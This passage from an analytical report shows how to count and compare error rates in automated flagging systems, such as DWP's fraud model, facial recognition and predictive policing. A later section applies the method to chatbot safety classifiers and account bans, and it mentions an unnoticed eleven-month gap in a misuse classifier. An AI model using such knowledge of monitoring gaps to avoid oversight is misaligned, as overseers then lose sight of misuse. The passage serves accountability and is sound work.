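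"Wrongly investigated" is a bit harsh, because the flag meant only that a claim was more likely than most to be incorrect. About a third of the flags were right, which is better than almost any sepsis alert. But DWP's own pilot had led it to expect that nearly two-thirds would be right, and that comparison is more damaging. The unnecessary reviews took up people's time and worried them, though for most the harm was probably much less than the harm of losing the benefit.

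In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records showed a parent leaving the country and no sign of a return. This was a simple match between two databases and needed no AI. Some of the parents had come home by a route that the records missed, and others had booked a trip and never gone. HMRC suspended the payments before checking with the families, who then had to prove that they still lived in the UK while going without the benefit.

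The count that mattered here was the number of families whose entitlement HMRC later confirmed. HMRC produced it only after journalists had reported individual cases and MPs had demanded figures. It showed that more than half of the families were still entitled. HMRC has since agreed to check tax records first and to give people a month to reply before it stops their payments. DWP's data has similar limits. In December 2025, after the suspensions, Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that in most cases "data is only an indication, rather than a definite sign" of a problem.

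The worst of the three cases happened in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The system sent claimants a questionnaire and could record fraud if they didn't answer in time, even if they had never seen it. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

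After claimants sued, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. It reversed 85% of the roughly 40,200 that the software had made alone and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. For nearly two years, the agency had counted findings of fraud as successes, and its statistics had no row for findings that a later check confirmed.

DWP calls human decisions its "ultimate safeguard", but 44% of Michigan's findings were wrong even with human involvement. The error rate was much higher without it, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Michigan's staff knew that the system suspected the person, whereas DWP's officials don't, so DWP's safeguard should work better. Checking a random sample of refusals would show whether it does.

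### What secrecy protects

DWP argues that publishing the figures would help criminals. In 2023 a minister refused to publish the results of trials of the advances model because they contained information that "fraudulent actors could use to defraud the benefit system", according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. In its transparency record, DWP withholds the model's "frequency and scale of usage" under a legal exemption for preventing and detecting crime. Trendall counted 17 fields with details removed.

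In an internal document, DWP counted 97,780 suspected cases of advances fraud by the end of 2019, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP has good reason to keep secret which answers raise an applicant's score, because a gang that knew could change its answers. The same reason applies to the threshold, the data sources and the signs that officials look for.

By contrast, an annual total, such as 20,000 requests flagged last year, doesn't help anyone fill in a form to avoid a flag. A fraudster could use it to work out the average odds of being flagged, but DWP's published figures already imply that those odds are below one in 25. The Metropolitan Police publishes its usual facial recognition threshold and a log of every deployment, even though wanted people could use both.

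DWP could therefore publish these totals once a year with little risk:

- requests scored, flagged, approved after a check, and refused
- the refusal rate in the control sample
- refusals later reversed, and refused applicants who went on to receive Universal Credit
- the delay for the slowest tenth of flagged requests that officials approved

Other figures need more care. Monthly totals might reveal when DWP had changed the threshold, and a very low recall might encourage people to attempt fraud. DWP could largely avoid the first problem by publishing rounded national figures after a year's delay. For recall, it could publish a range or give the exact figure to auditors.

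Some scrutiny already takes place in private. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA publication *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed IMA staff classified information that satisfied them that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is better than no scrutiny, but outsiders have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence. MPs have the same difficulty. At the December 2025 hearing Anna Dixon accepted that officials couldn't describe individual controls in detail, but pointed out that the committee still had to judge value for money.

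DWP is also inconsistent about what it keeps secret. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a study of its responses to freedom of information requests, found that people who complained to the regulator about a refusal got information that people who accepted a refusal did not. If DWP can safely release a figure to someone who complains, it can probably release it to everyone. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" with the transparency records, which have no such complaints route.

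The wording of a request matters too. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year, and what proportion had been upheld. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That may be accurate, since an official who checks a flagged advance is not conducting a fraud investigation. It would be better to ask, in the department's own terms, how many advance requests the model predicted to be high risk and how many of those an official then refused.

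## Comparing groups at each stage

The counts in the previous section treat everyone who asked for an advance as one group. Totals like these can hide unequal treatment, even when some of the usual measures are identical for everyone. The invented system from earlier sections scored a million people and raised 10,890 flags, of which 900 were right. Suppose that 800,000 of those people belong to group A and 200,000 to group B:

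| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True cases | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Right flags | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 3,996 | 5,994 | 9,990 |
| Flag rate | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 0.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of true cases missed | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The system is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of true cases, but it flags innocent members of group B six times as often. The reason is that true cases are six times as common in group B. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $p$ for precision. The false positive rate is then:

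$$f = \frac{b}{1-b} \times r \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If $r$ and $p$ are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It explains why both sides were roughly right in a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor replied that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups.

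A fair comparison therefore needs four rates for each group:

1. The flag rate (flags ÷ people scored) shows how often the system exposes each group to a check.
2. Precision can reveal that the system flags one group on weaker evidence.
3. The false positive rate measures the burden on people who did nothing wrong.
4. The miss rate (missed cases ÷ true cases) matters most when a flag brings help, as a sepsis alert does.

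The operator should then repeat the first three comparisons for actions, because reviewers may dismiss wrong flags more readily in one group than in another. The operator should also report the count behind each rate, since ratios for small groups can vary widely by chance.

### The advances model, group by group

DWP's fairness assessment of its fraud model for Universal Credit advances covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. According to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, this was the first time DWP had published detailed information on its fairness analysis. DWP included only one request per claimant, chosen at random, so the figures are close to a count of people.

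DWP published ratios instead of rates. It divided each group's referral rate, and then its precision, by those of a comparison group, which was always the group with the most requests. A referral counts as correct if the official refused the advance. To get from these ratios to the burden on honest applicants, suppose that a group is $R$ times as likely to face a referral as the comparison group, and that its precision is $P$ times as high. If precision in the comparison group is $p$, wrongful referrals per advance scored differ by a factor of:

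$$R \times \frac{1 - Pp}{1 - p}$$

DWP has not published $p$. The table assumes that it is 30% in every comparison group, and the last column uses 10% as a check. (The limits worked out in the previous section suggest that officials refuse somewhere between 4% and 30% of flagged requests.)

| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Precision | Wrongful referrals if *p* is 30% | Wrongful referrals if *p* is 10% |
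|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Aged 66+ | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 65 | 53 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Reported an illness | No illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

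The model's flags were almost as precise for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but it wrongly referred non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often, so similar precision did not mean a similar burden. This result hardly depends on the assumption about $p$. The comparison divides wrongful referrals by all requests, whereas the false positive rate divides them by honest requests only, but using honest requests would make little difference unless a large share of a group's requests were fraudulent.

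For people aged 55 to 65, the model made about three times as many wrongful referrals per request. The model's lower precision for this group explains a factor of at most about 1.2, and the rest comes from how often it referred them. The absolute risk was still modest, because the previous section's 2% limit for 35- to 44-year-olds implies that the model flagged no more than about 6% of people aged 55 to 65.

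DWP urges caution about the ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data. Its exact value is uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference that large. People of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner, and the model may have learned to treat unusual claims as suspicious. This could also be part of the reason precision is poor for couples. DWP could check by analysing couples with a partner in this age group separately.

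### Testing the department's reading

DWP compares the referral and precision columns. If both ratios are above one, or both are below it, DWP calls them "consistent" and treats this as a sign of a "good" outcome. It argues that the model then refers each group at a rate that matches how common fraud is among that group's requests.

This doesn't follow. A group's precision is its base rate of fraud multiplied by its recall and divided by its referral rate. If the model referred each group in proportion to its base rate and caught the same share of fraud in each, precision would be the same for every group, and every number in the precision column would be one, whatever the referral column showed.

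By that standard, 0.97 for non-UK nationals is the best figure in the table, and 0.24 for couples is nearly the worst. If 30% of the flags on single claimants are correct, only about 7% of the flags on couples are. DWP rates the result for couples as "good" because both ratios are below one. But if precision for single claimants is above about 21%, the model wrongly refers couples more often than single people, even though it refers couples less often overall.

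DWP also describes the precision for non-UK nationals inconsistently, as "equivalent" to that for UK nationals in one place and "reduced" in another. The first description is better because the difference was not statistically significant.

The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group doesn't mean its members commit more fraud. That is a good reason not to blame the group, but its honest members still face the extra checks.

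DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", though it promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities for age and nationality. It had reached a similar conclusion after an internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, that analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP was running a fairness analysis every week in 2024. If it still does, it could easily publish the same ratios for the months before and after the retraining.

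The ratio of 2.27 is compatible with DWP's assurance to the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) that nationality is not a risk factor, because the model may use other details that tend to differ between UK and non-UK nationals. But the IMA went further and concluded that the EU citizens it protects are not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage". DWP's published figures don't separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals. If the model refers both groups at a similar rate, the IMA's conclusion is correct only if an extra check and a day's delay don't count as a disadvantage.

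### The outcome test

Economists call a comparison of precision between groups an *outcome test*. The idea goes back to Gary Becker's work on discrimination, which he began in the 1950s. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black applicants who get loans should default less often. By contrast, if police officers search one group on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often.

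John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd used this test in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001). Black drivers made up 63% of the drivers police searched on a Maryland motorway, but only about 18% of the drivers on the road. Officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers, so the researchers found no evidence of bias against Black drivers. Officers found drugs on only 11% of the Hispanic drivers they searched, which suggested bias against Hispanic drivers.

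The test is popular because it needs no information about people whom nobody searched, which is usually the hardest information to get. Its main weakness is that it compares averages, while bias concerns the weakest case that an officer would still act on. The example below has three groups of 200 suspicious drivers, and assumes that officers know each driver's true chance of carrying drugs:

| Group | Drivers whom officers search | Searches that find drugs | Lowest risk searched |
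|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with a 20% risk and 100 with a 60% risk | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20% |
| B | 180 with a 20% risk and 20 with a 60% risk | 48 of 200 (24%) | 20% |
| C | 100 with a 40% risk, but not another 100 with a 20% risk | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40% |

Officers apply the same standard to groups A and B, but the outcome test suggests bias against B because fewer drivers in B are high-risk. The test shows no bias between A and C, even though officers search drivers in A on suspicions they would ignore in C. The test can therefore indicate bias where there is none or miss real discrimination.

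Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel showed that this matters in practice in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017). Their *threshold test* uses each group's search rate and success rate together to estimate how risk varies among its drivers and the level of risk at which officers decide to search. Many combinations of these estimates could fit the figures from a single police department, so the researchers narrowed them down by analysing 100 departments together and assuming that risk differs between groups in a similar way in each.

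They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Searches of white and Black drivers succeeded at similar rates, about 32% and 29%. The estimated thresholds differed much more, roughly 15% for white drivers and 7% for Black drivers, so officers seem to have searched Black drivers on much weaker suspicion. This is better evidence than the success rates alone, but it depends on assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution, which nobody can observe directly.

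DWP doesn't need to make those assumptions, because it has a risk score for every request. The low precision for people aged 55 to 65 could mean that the model overestimates their risk, or that more of their requests score just above the threshold, as in group B. DWP could tell these explanations apart by comparing refusal rates for older and younger applicants with the same score. If officials refuse the older ones less often, the model is overestimating their risk.

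An outcome test also needs a confirmed outcome that is equally reliable for every group. Drugs found in a car are fairly objective evidence, but a refused advance is one official's judgment. Suppose that officials wrongly refuse one in ten honest non-UK nationals because their documents are unfamiliar, and make no such mistakes with UK nationals. If they refuse 29% of the non-UK nationals whom the model flags, only about 21% of those flags are correct. The model would then be less precise for non-UK nationals, even though its measured precision is nearly equal for the two groups. Hiding the model's score from officials doesn't prevent this, because they can still see the documents.

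DWP could look for this problem in the random sample of low-risk requests that it also sends to officials. If officials refuse many more non-UK than UK nationals in that sample too, that would be a reason to recheck the refusals. The same sample could show how much fraud the model misses in each group, but DWP has published no such breakdown.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Of the nine characteristics that Britain's Equality Act protects, DWP measured only age. The Universal Credit application includes optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer other than "prefer not to say", and fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged did.

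Big Brother Watch treats nationality, illness and couple status as stand-ins for ethnicity, disability and marital status. DWP rejects this and is partly right, because many couples aren't married, some illnesses don't meet the legal definition of a disability, and many non-white claimants are British. But DWP also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is misleading because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race as including nationality. The ratio of 2.27 therefore concerns a protected characteristic, though it is weak evidence about ethnicity.

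DWP is right to be wary of incomplete data. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people and 600 of them answer the ethnicity question, 150 of whom are Black. The Black share of everyone flagged could then be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on the other 400. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't answer, so even a 70% response rate leaves a range of 30 percentage points. Publishing the range would still be more useful than publishing nothing, because a large enough disparity would show up even in a wide range.

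DWP could study the burden on honest people more cheaply. That burden falls on applicants whom the model flagged and officials then approved. Many of them will stay on Universal Credit for months, so DWP could ask a random sample of them, and a sample of people the model never flagged, to answer the equality questions. Fraudsters who skip the questions or lie would affect this comparison much less.

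In his question about AI referrals, the MP Ben Spencer also asked for rates by protected characteristic. The October 2026 reply, published by UK Parliament, gave none, although DWP had published age ratios 15 months earlier.

### Eight false alerts out of ten

Groups can also be hard to compare when nobody has counted the people who passed through an earlier stage. Eight of the Met's ten false facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 concerned Black people. According to the BBC, the force called this a "very small sample size" and said that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

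Whether that is true depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If a passing face has the same chance of a false alert whatever the person's ethnicity, then the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts concern Black people is:

| Black share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's residents in the 2021 census) | 0.0004% |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
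| 50% | 5.5% |

The imbalance is statistically significant by the usual two-sided test unless at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black. The BBC and *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) quote the same passage from the force's statement, which doesn't give the percentage the force assumed. The Met had planned to include a demographic analysis of the watchlist and the alerts in its annual report, so that report is the first place to look for the assumption.

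A figure of 44% seems too high, since no London borough was even 30% Black in the 2021 census. Garbett, who wants the Met to stop using the technology, found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 (63%) were in wards where the White share of residents was below the London average. That is a moderate imbalance, and many of the non-White residents of those wards are Asian. Westminster has had the most deployments of any borough since 2020, with 75, and less than a tenth of its residents are Black. People passing a camera on a high street may differ from local residents, but probably not by enough to reach 44% across more than three million faces.

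The Met may instead have meant, for example, that its results are consistent with laboratory tests. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 report on the NEC algorithm, Black volunteers triggered more false alerts than others at lenient thresholds, but strict thresholds produced too few false alerts to compare groups. Even if that test had found no significant difference, the result would not apply to the ten alerts on the street.

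The size of the difference is more informative than whether it is statistically significant. If a quarter of the faces were Black, the false alert rate was about one in 98,000 for Black people and one in 1.2 million for everyone else, a twelvefold difference. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about two to more than 100. If half of the faces were Black, the best estimate would still be a fourfold difference, though the interval would include a ratio of one, meaning no difference. The risk to any one passer-by is small in every case.

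Ten alerts are also too few to rule out a serious problem. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black and their risk of a false alert was double everyone else's, a standard test on ten alerts would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. The Met's log lists another 17 false alerts in 2026, so publishing the ethnicity of those people would nearly triple the sample. Observers could estimate the make-up of the crowd by recording the apparent ethnicity of passers-by for a few randomly chosen minutes at each deployment.

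A higher rate of false matches for Black people could result from the makeup of the watchlist, even if the algorithm recognises them as accurately as anyone else. People are most likely to match someone who looks like them, so a watchlist with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match. The remedy might then be to change the watchlist, but the effect on the people stopped would be the same whatever the cause.

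The test also doesn't account for the choice of locations. Suppose 45% of the people scanned were Black because the Met had put most of its cameras in areas with many Black residents. Eight out of ten false alerts being for Black people would no longer be statistically significant, but Black Londoners would still bear far more than their share of the false alerts. To detect that, a reader would have to compare the racial makeup of the people scanned with that of London's population.

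### When patrols confirm the forecast

Police decisions about where to look can also distort the records that later decisions depend on. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols there. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The system divides 100 patrols in that ratio, and each patrol finds one crime. The new records show 60 and 40 again, so the forecast looks accurate. If the system instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the recorded totals after ten rounds are 1,060 and 40.

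Comparing precision between the districts would not expose the problem, because every patrol finds a crime wherever it goes. Comparing the number of crimes found per patrol would help in the first version, since the rate is one in both districts. In the second version, nobody patrols the second district, so it has no rate to compare.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this effect with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold such software, on the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. Using a national health survey, they estimated that drug use was spread across the city, but police had recorded most drug crime in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white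 people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When the researchers simulated patrols finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those areas rose further.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues model predictive policing as draws from an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and return the ball, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime, so that patrols find crime there slightly more often, its share of the balls approaches 100% over time.

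The researchers correct for this by counting fewer of the crimes that patrols find in heavily patrolled areas. If 80% of the balls belong to one district, the police add a ball for only 20% of the crimes they find there, and for 80% of those they find in the other district. The first district's share then settles at a level that reflects the two crime rates. Public reports also weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. The problem should therefore be worse for drug offences than for burglaries.

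Both papers relied on simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, reports a real trial in Los Angeles. Officers followed an algorithm's forecasts on some days and human analysts' forecasts on others, with the days assigned at random. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, though the random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. The algorithm was probably not much worse than the analysts, but the trial can't show that either was unbiased, since both worked from the same crime records.

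Facial recognition could create a similar loop if arrests at one deployment made an area look more criminal and so led police to return. The Met mostly chooses areas where crime is high or rising fastest. Officers told Garbett that arrests from deployments don't count towards an area's crime rate, and Garbett has asked the Mayor to confirm this publicly. If that is true, it removes the most direct route for feedback.

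The advances model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past requests, may have the same problem. If the training data includes only requests that the model or another fraud check flagged, retraining will keep adding data about the groups the model already flags, and little about fraud elsewhere. The low-risk requests that DWP picks at random for officials to check could prevent this, just as sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts would, but only if DWP includes them when it retrains the model. Whether it does is unclear, because DWP withholds the description of the model's training data.

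## Applying the method to AI chatbots

Unlike a fraud model, which detects one kind of problem, a general-purpose chatbot responds to whatever people type, so its developer has to monitor for many kinds, from users in a suicidal crisis to users who want help with a cyberattack. The stage table still works, but each problem needs its own column because the base rates and the steps that follow a flag differ.

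### From a conversation to a ban or a crisis line

On a typical service, *classifiers* (programs that sort text or images into categories) score conversations for signs of misuse or distress. After a flag, the chatbot may refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, and a human reviewer may read the conversation. The company may warn the user or ban the account, and a banned user can usually appeal. In the most serious cases, the company may contact the police or emergency services. The last stage is whether anyone came to harm.

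Operators should treat misuse flags and distress flags separately because they involve different risks to the user. The main risk with misuse flags is a wrongful ban, while with distress it is that the system misses the distress, or flags it correctly and then replies badly. The reply is the action taken on a distress flag, so the operator should count how often it was wrong.

### What two companies publish

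OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published figures for different parts of the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress. On a page called the Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) counts bans, appeals and reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US tipline. A dash means that the source has no figure for that stage:

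| Stage | OpenAI's post, October 2025 | Anthropic's hub, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | about 800 million weekly users (from its chief executive) | – |
| Flagged | 0.15% of weekly users for suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% for psychosis or mania | – |
| Reviewed by a person | – | – |
| Acted on | poor replies down by 65%, but no rate | 11.4 million accounts banned |
| Reported outside the company | – | 15,079 reports to NCMEC |
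| Contested | – | 398,000 appeals |
| Reversed | – | 42,000 bans |
| Confirmed right or wrong | – | – |
| Missed | – | – |

OpenAI's post covers the start of the process, and Anthropic's hub covers the end. Readers can't combine the two columns because they describe different products, periods and problems. Neither source covers the steps in between. For violations involving child sexual abuse, Anthropic lists several steps short of a ban, including warnings and changes to the user's prompt, but the hub gives no counts for them.

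Neither source has a row for direct referrals to police. Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for user data, but a referral count would instead cover the cases that the company itself chose to pass on.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million earlier that month. On that count, the 0.15% whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent are 1.2 million people a week, and the 0.07% whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania are 560,000. Windows Central describes the second group as "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help", but OpenAI's estimate includes them whether or not they asked for help.

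OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one of the three groups, so the share in at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37%, or 1.2 to 3 million people.

A weekly figure doesn't give a yearly one either. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be 62 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting accounts over a whole year.

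OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain "explicit or implicit" signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but its 0.15% estimate for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore not show how many such messages each person sent.

### When the flag is the only measure

Police can check a facial recognition alert by speaking to the person, but nobody has a separate record of which ChatGPT users are suicidal. The software that flags them may also be the only way to estimate how common they are. This is a serious problem when the true rate is so low.

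Suppose that 0.15% of 800 million users truly show the signs, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | People per week |
|---|---|
| Users who show the signs | 1,200,000 |
| Right flags | 1,080,000 |
| Wrong flags | 7,988,000 |
| All flags | 9,068,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of users, but only 12% of the flags are correct, so treating the flag rate as the true rate would overstate the true rate nearly eightfold. Human review on this scale would also be very expensive, since at five minutes per person it would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

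Whether 12% is good enough depends on the action. Showing a crisis line to eight million people who don't need it is a minor nuisance, and probably worth it to reach a million who might. Sending the police to those eight million people would do serious harm. A company that takes both actions needs a much higher threshold for sending the police, and should report the statistics for each action separately.

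OpenAI's 0.15% can't be the raw output of a classifier with a 1% false positive rate, since wrong flags alone would exceed it. The company must have used something stricter or corrected the result. Its post acknowledges the trade-off between precision and recall and warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly, but gives no figure for either measure. If the 0.15% is an uncorrected flag rate, the true rate depends heavily on both. Write $g$ for the share of users flagged, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Rearranging $g = br + (1-b)f$ gives the true rate:

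$$b = \frac{g-f}{r-f}$$

| False positive rate | Recall | True rate | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 0% | 90% | 0.17% | 1.3 million |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.06% | 440,000 |

Even with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, which is excellent by most standards, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The 1.2 million figure is therefore only a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. It also can't be used to track a trend unless the classifier stays the same, and OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable.

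Flag counts also depend on whether the classifier was running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. A drop in flags during such a gap would look like a drop in misuse. A monthly count of the conversations each classifier scored would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

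### Checking the replies

OpenAI estimates that, in actual use, an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's standards. Like DWP's figure of 2.9 for its fraud model, this is a ratio given without the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how common such replies were before or after the update.

OpenAI does give rates for its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting the standard, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says that the error rates don't represent normal use. Readers therefore can't use the remaining 9% to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people got a poor reply each week. The number would be 108,000 at a rate of 9%, but 12,000 at a rate of 1%. To make that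 estimate, readers would need OpenAI to publish the rate in actual use.

Even that rate would presumably cover only conversations that OpenAI's classifier had detected. If the chatbot missed the signs and replied as though nothing was wrong, the classifier may have missed them too.

### Why outcomes stay unconfirmed

A chatbot company usually sees only what the user types, so it can't tell whether someone who stops writing has recovered, died or switched to another chatbot. A user who was in danger and got help leaves much the same record as one who was never in danger. Some people write about suicide for a novel or on behalf of a friend, and some people in danger never mention it.

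Random checks would help test whether the classifier labels conversations correctly, which is the first part of the problem. But if the true rate is 0.15%, estimating it to within a fifth would require a random sample of about 64,000 users. Reviewers would have to read all these users' private conversations to find about 96 people who showed the signs. Many users would reasonably object, even if the company removed their names. Checking 1,000 flagged conversations would be far less intrusive and would give a good estimate of precision, though not of recall.

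Reviewers make mistakes too. Clinicians who rated whether replies in OpenAI's study were desirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Judging whether a user is at risk is a different task, but probably not much easier. As with sepsis in children, an error rate of 0.2% would produce more false cases than real ones.

Recall would be easier to measure by starting from known outcomes, as researchers in Durham did with gunshot injuries. A hospital could ask patients who had survived a suicide attempt whether they had used a chatbot and, if so, whether they would share their recent conversations. The company could then check how many of these patients its classifier had flagged. Patients who agreed might not be typical, and the sample would leave out everyone who died, but every case would be a known suicide attempt.

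### Eight times as many bans

Anthropic's enforcement counts are easier to interpret because they go back to 2024. In the second half of that year, Anthropic (2025) banned 1.1 million accounts. The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to a later edition from Anthropic (2025), before rising steeply:

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
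|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two rows, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but successful appeals rose 25-fold. If the same sorts of users appealed and Anthropic judged their appeals in the same way, the share of bans that were wrong roughly tripled. Alternatively, reviewers may have become more lenient, or one faulty rule may have banned thousands of people whose accounts Anthropic then restored together. Many of the extra banned accounts may have been fakes created in bulk, though the steady appeal rate would then be a little surprising.

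As with content moderation, the success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of bans were wrong. In the latest half-year, Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans, and users didn't appeal 96.5% of them, so anywhere from 0.4% to 97% could have been wrong. If wrongly banned users were four times as likely to appeal as others, the error rate would be about 3%, or more than 300,000 accounts. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 bans, as Meta already does with removed posts.

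The total also combines bans for breaking the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries can use Claude. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as someone who tried to make a weapon. A breakdown by reason would show which kind of ban drove the increase.

Anthropic changed the unit it used for its child safety figures. It counted 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a single report can include several files. If Anthropic's reports contained about three files each, the average across all platforms in 2025, the number of files rose about ninefold rather than threefold.

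The 2026 figures do include a useful split by detection method. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. (These add up to 14,825, and there is no explanation on the hub for the other 254.) A hash match is fairly strong evidence because someone has usually checked the original image. The classifier's reports are more likely to be wrong, so a count of how many the police confirmed would be most useful for those.

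### Reports modelled on social media

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, February 2024) proposed that developers publish regular reports on their AI models, as social media companies do on their practices. Google's 2010 report already covered two stages of a funnel, with 398 requests from Brazil to remove content and 68 that Google complied with.

In those reports, each company chose what to include and how to measure it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to avoid this weakness by giving every developer the same fixed list of 100 items, set by outsiders. A company that withheld an item would keep its field in the report, leave it empty, and give a reason where possible. The items on enforcement include how often users break the rules, how accurately the developer detects violations, and whether users can appeal. The proposal also distinguishes detected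 violations from all violations, and suggests using random samples to estimate the total.

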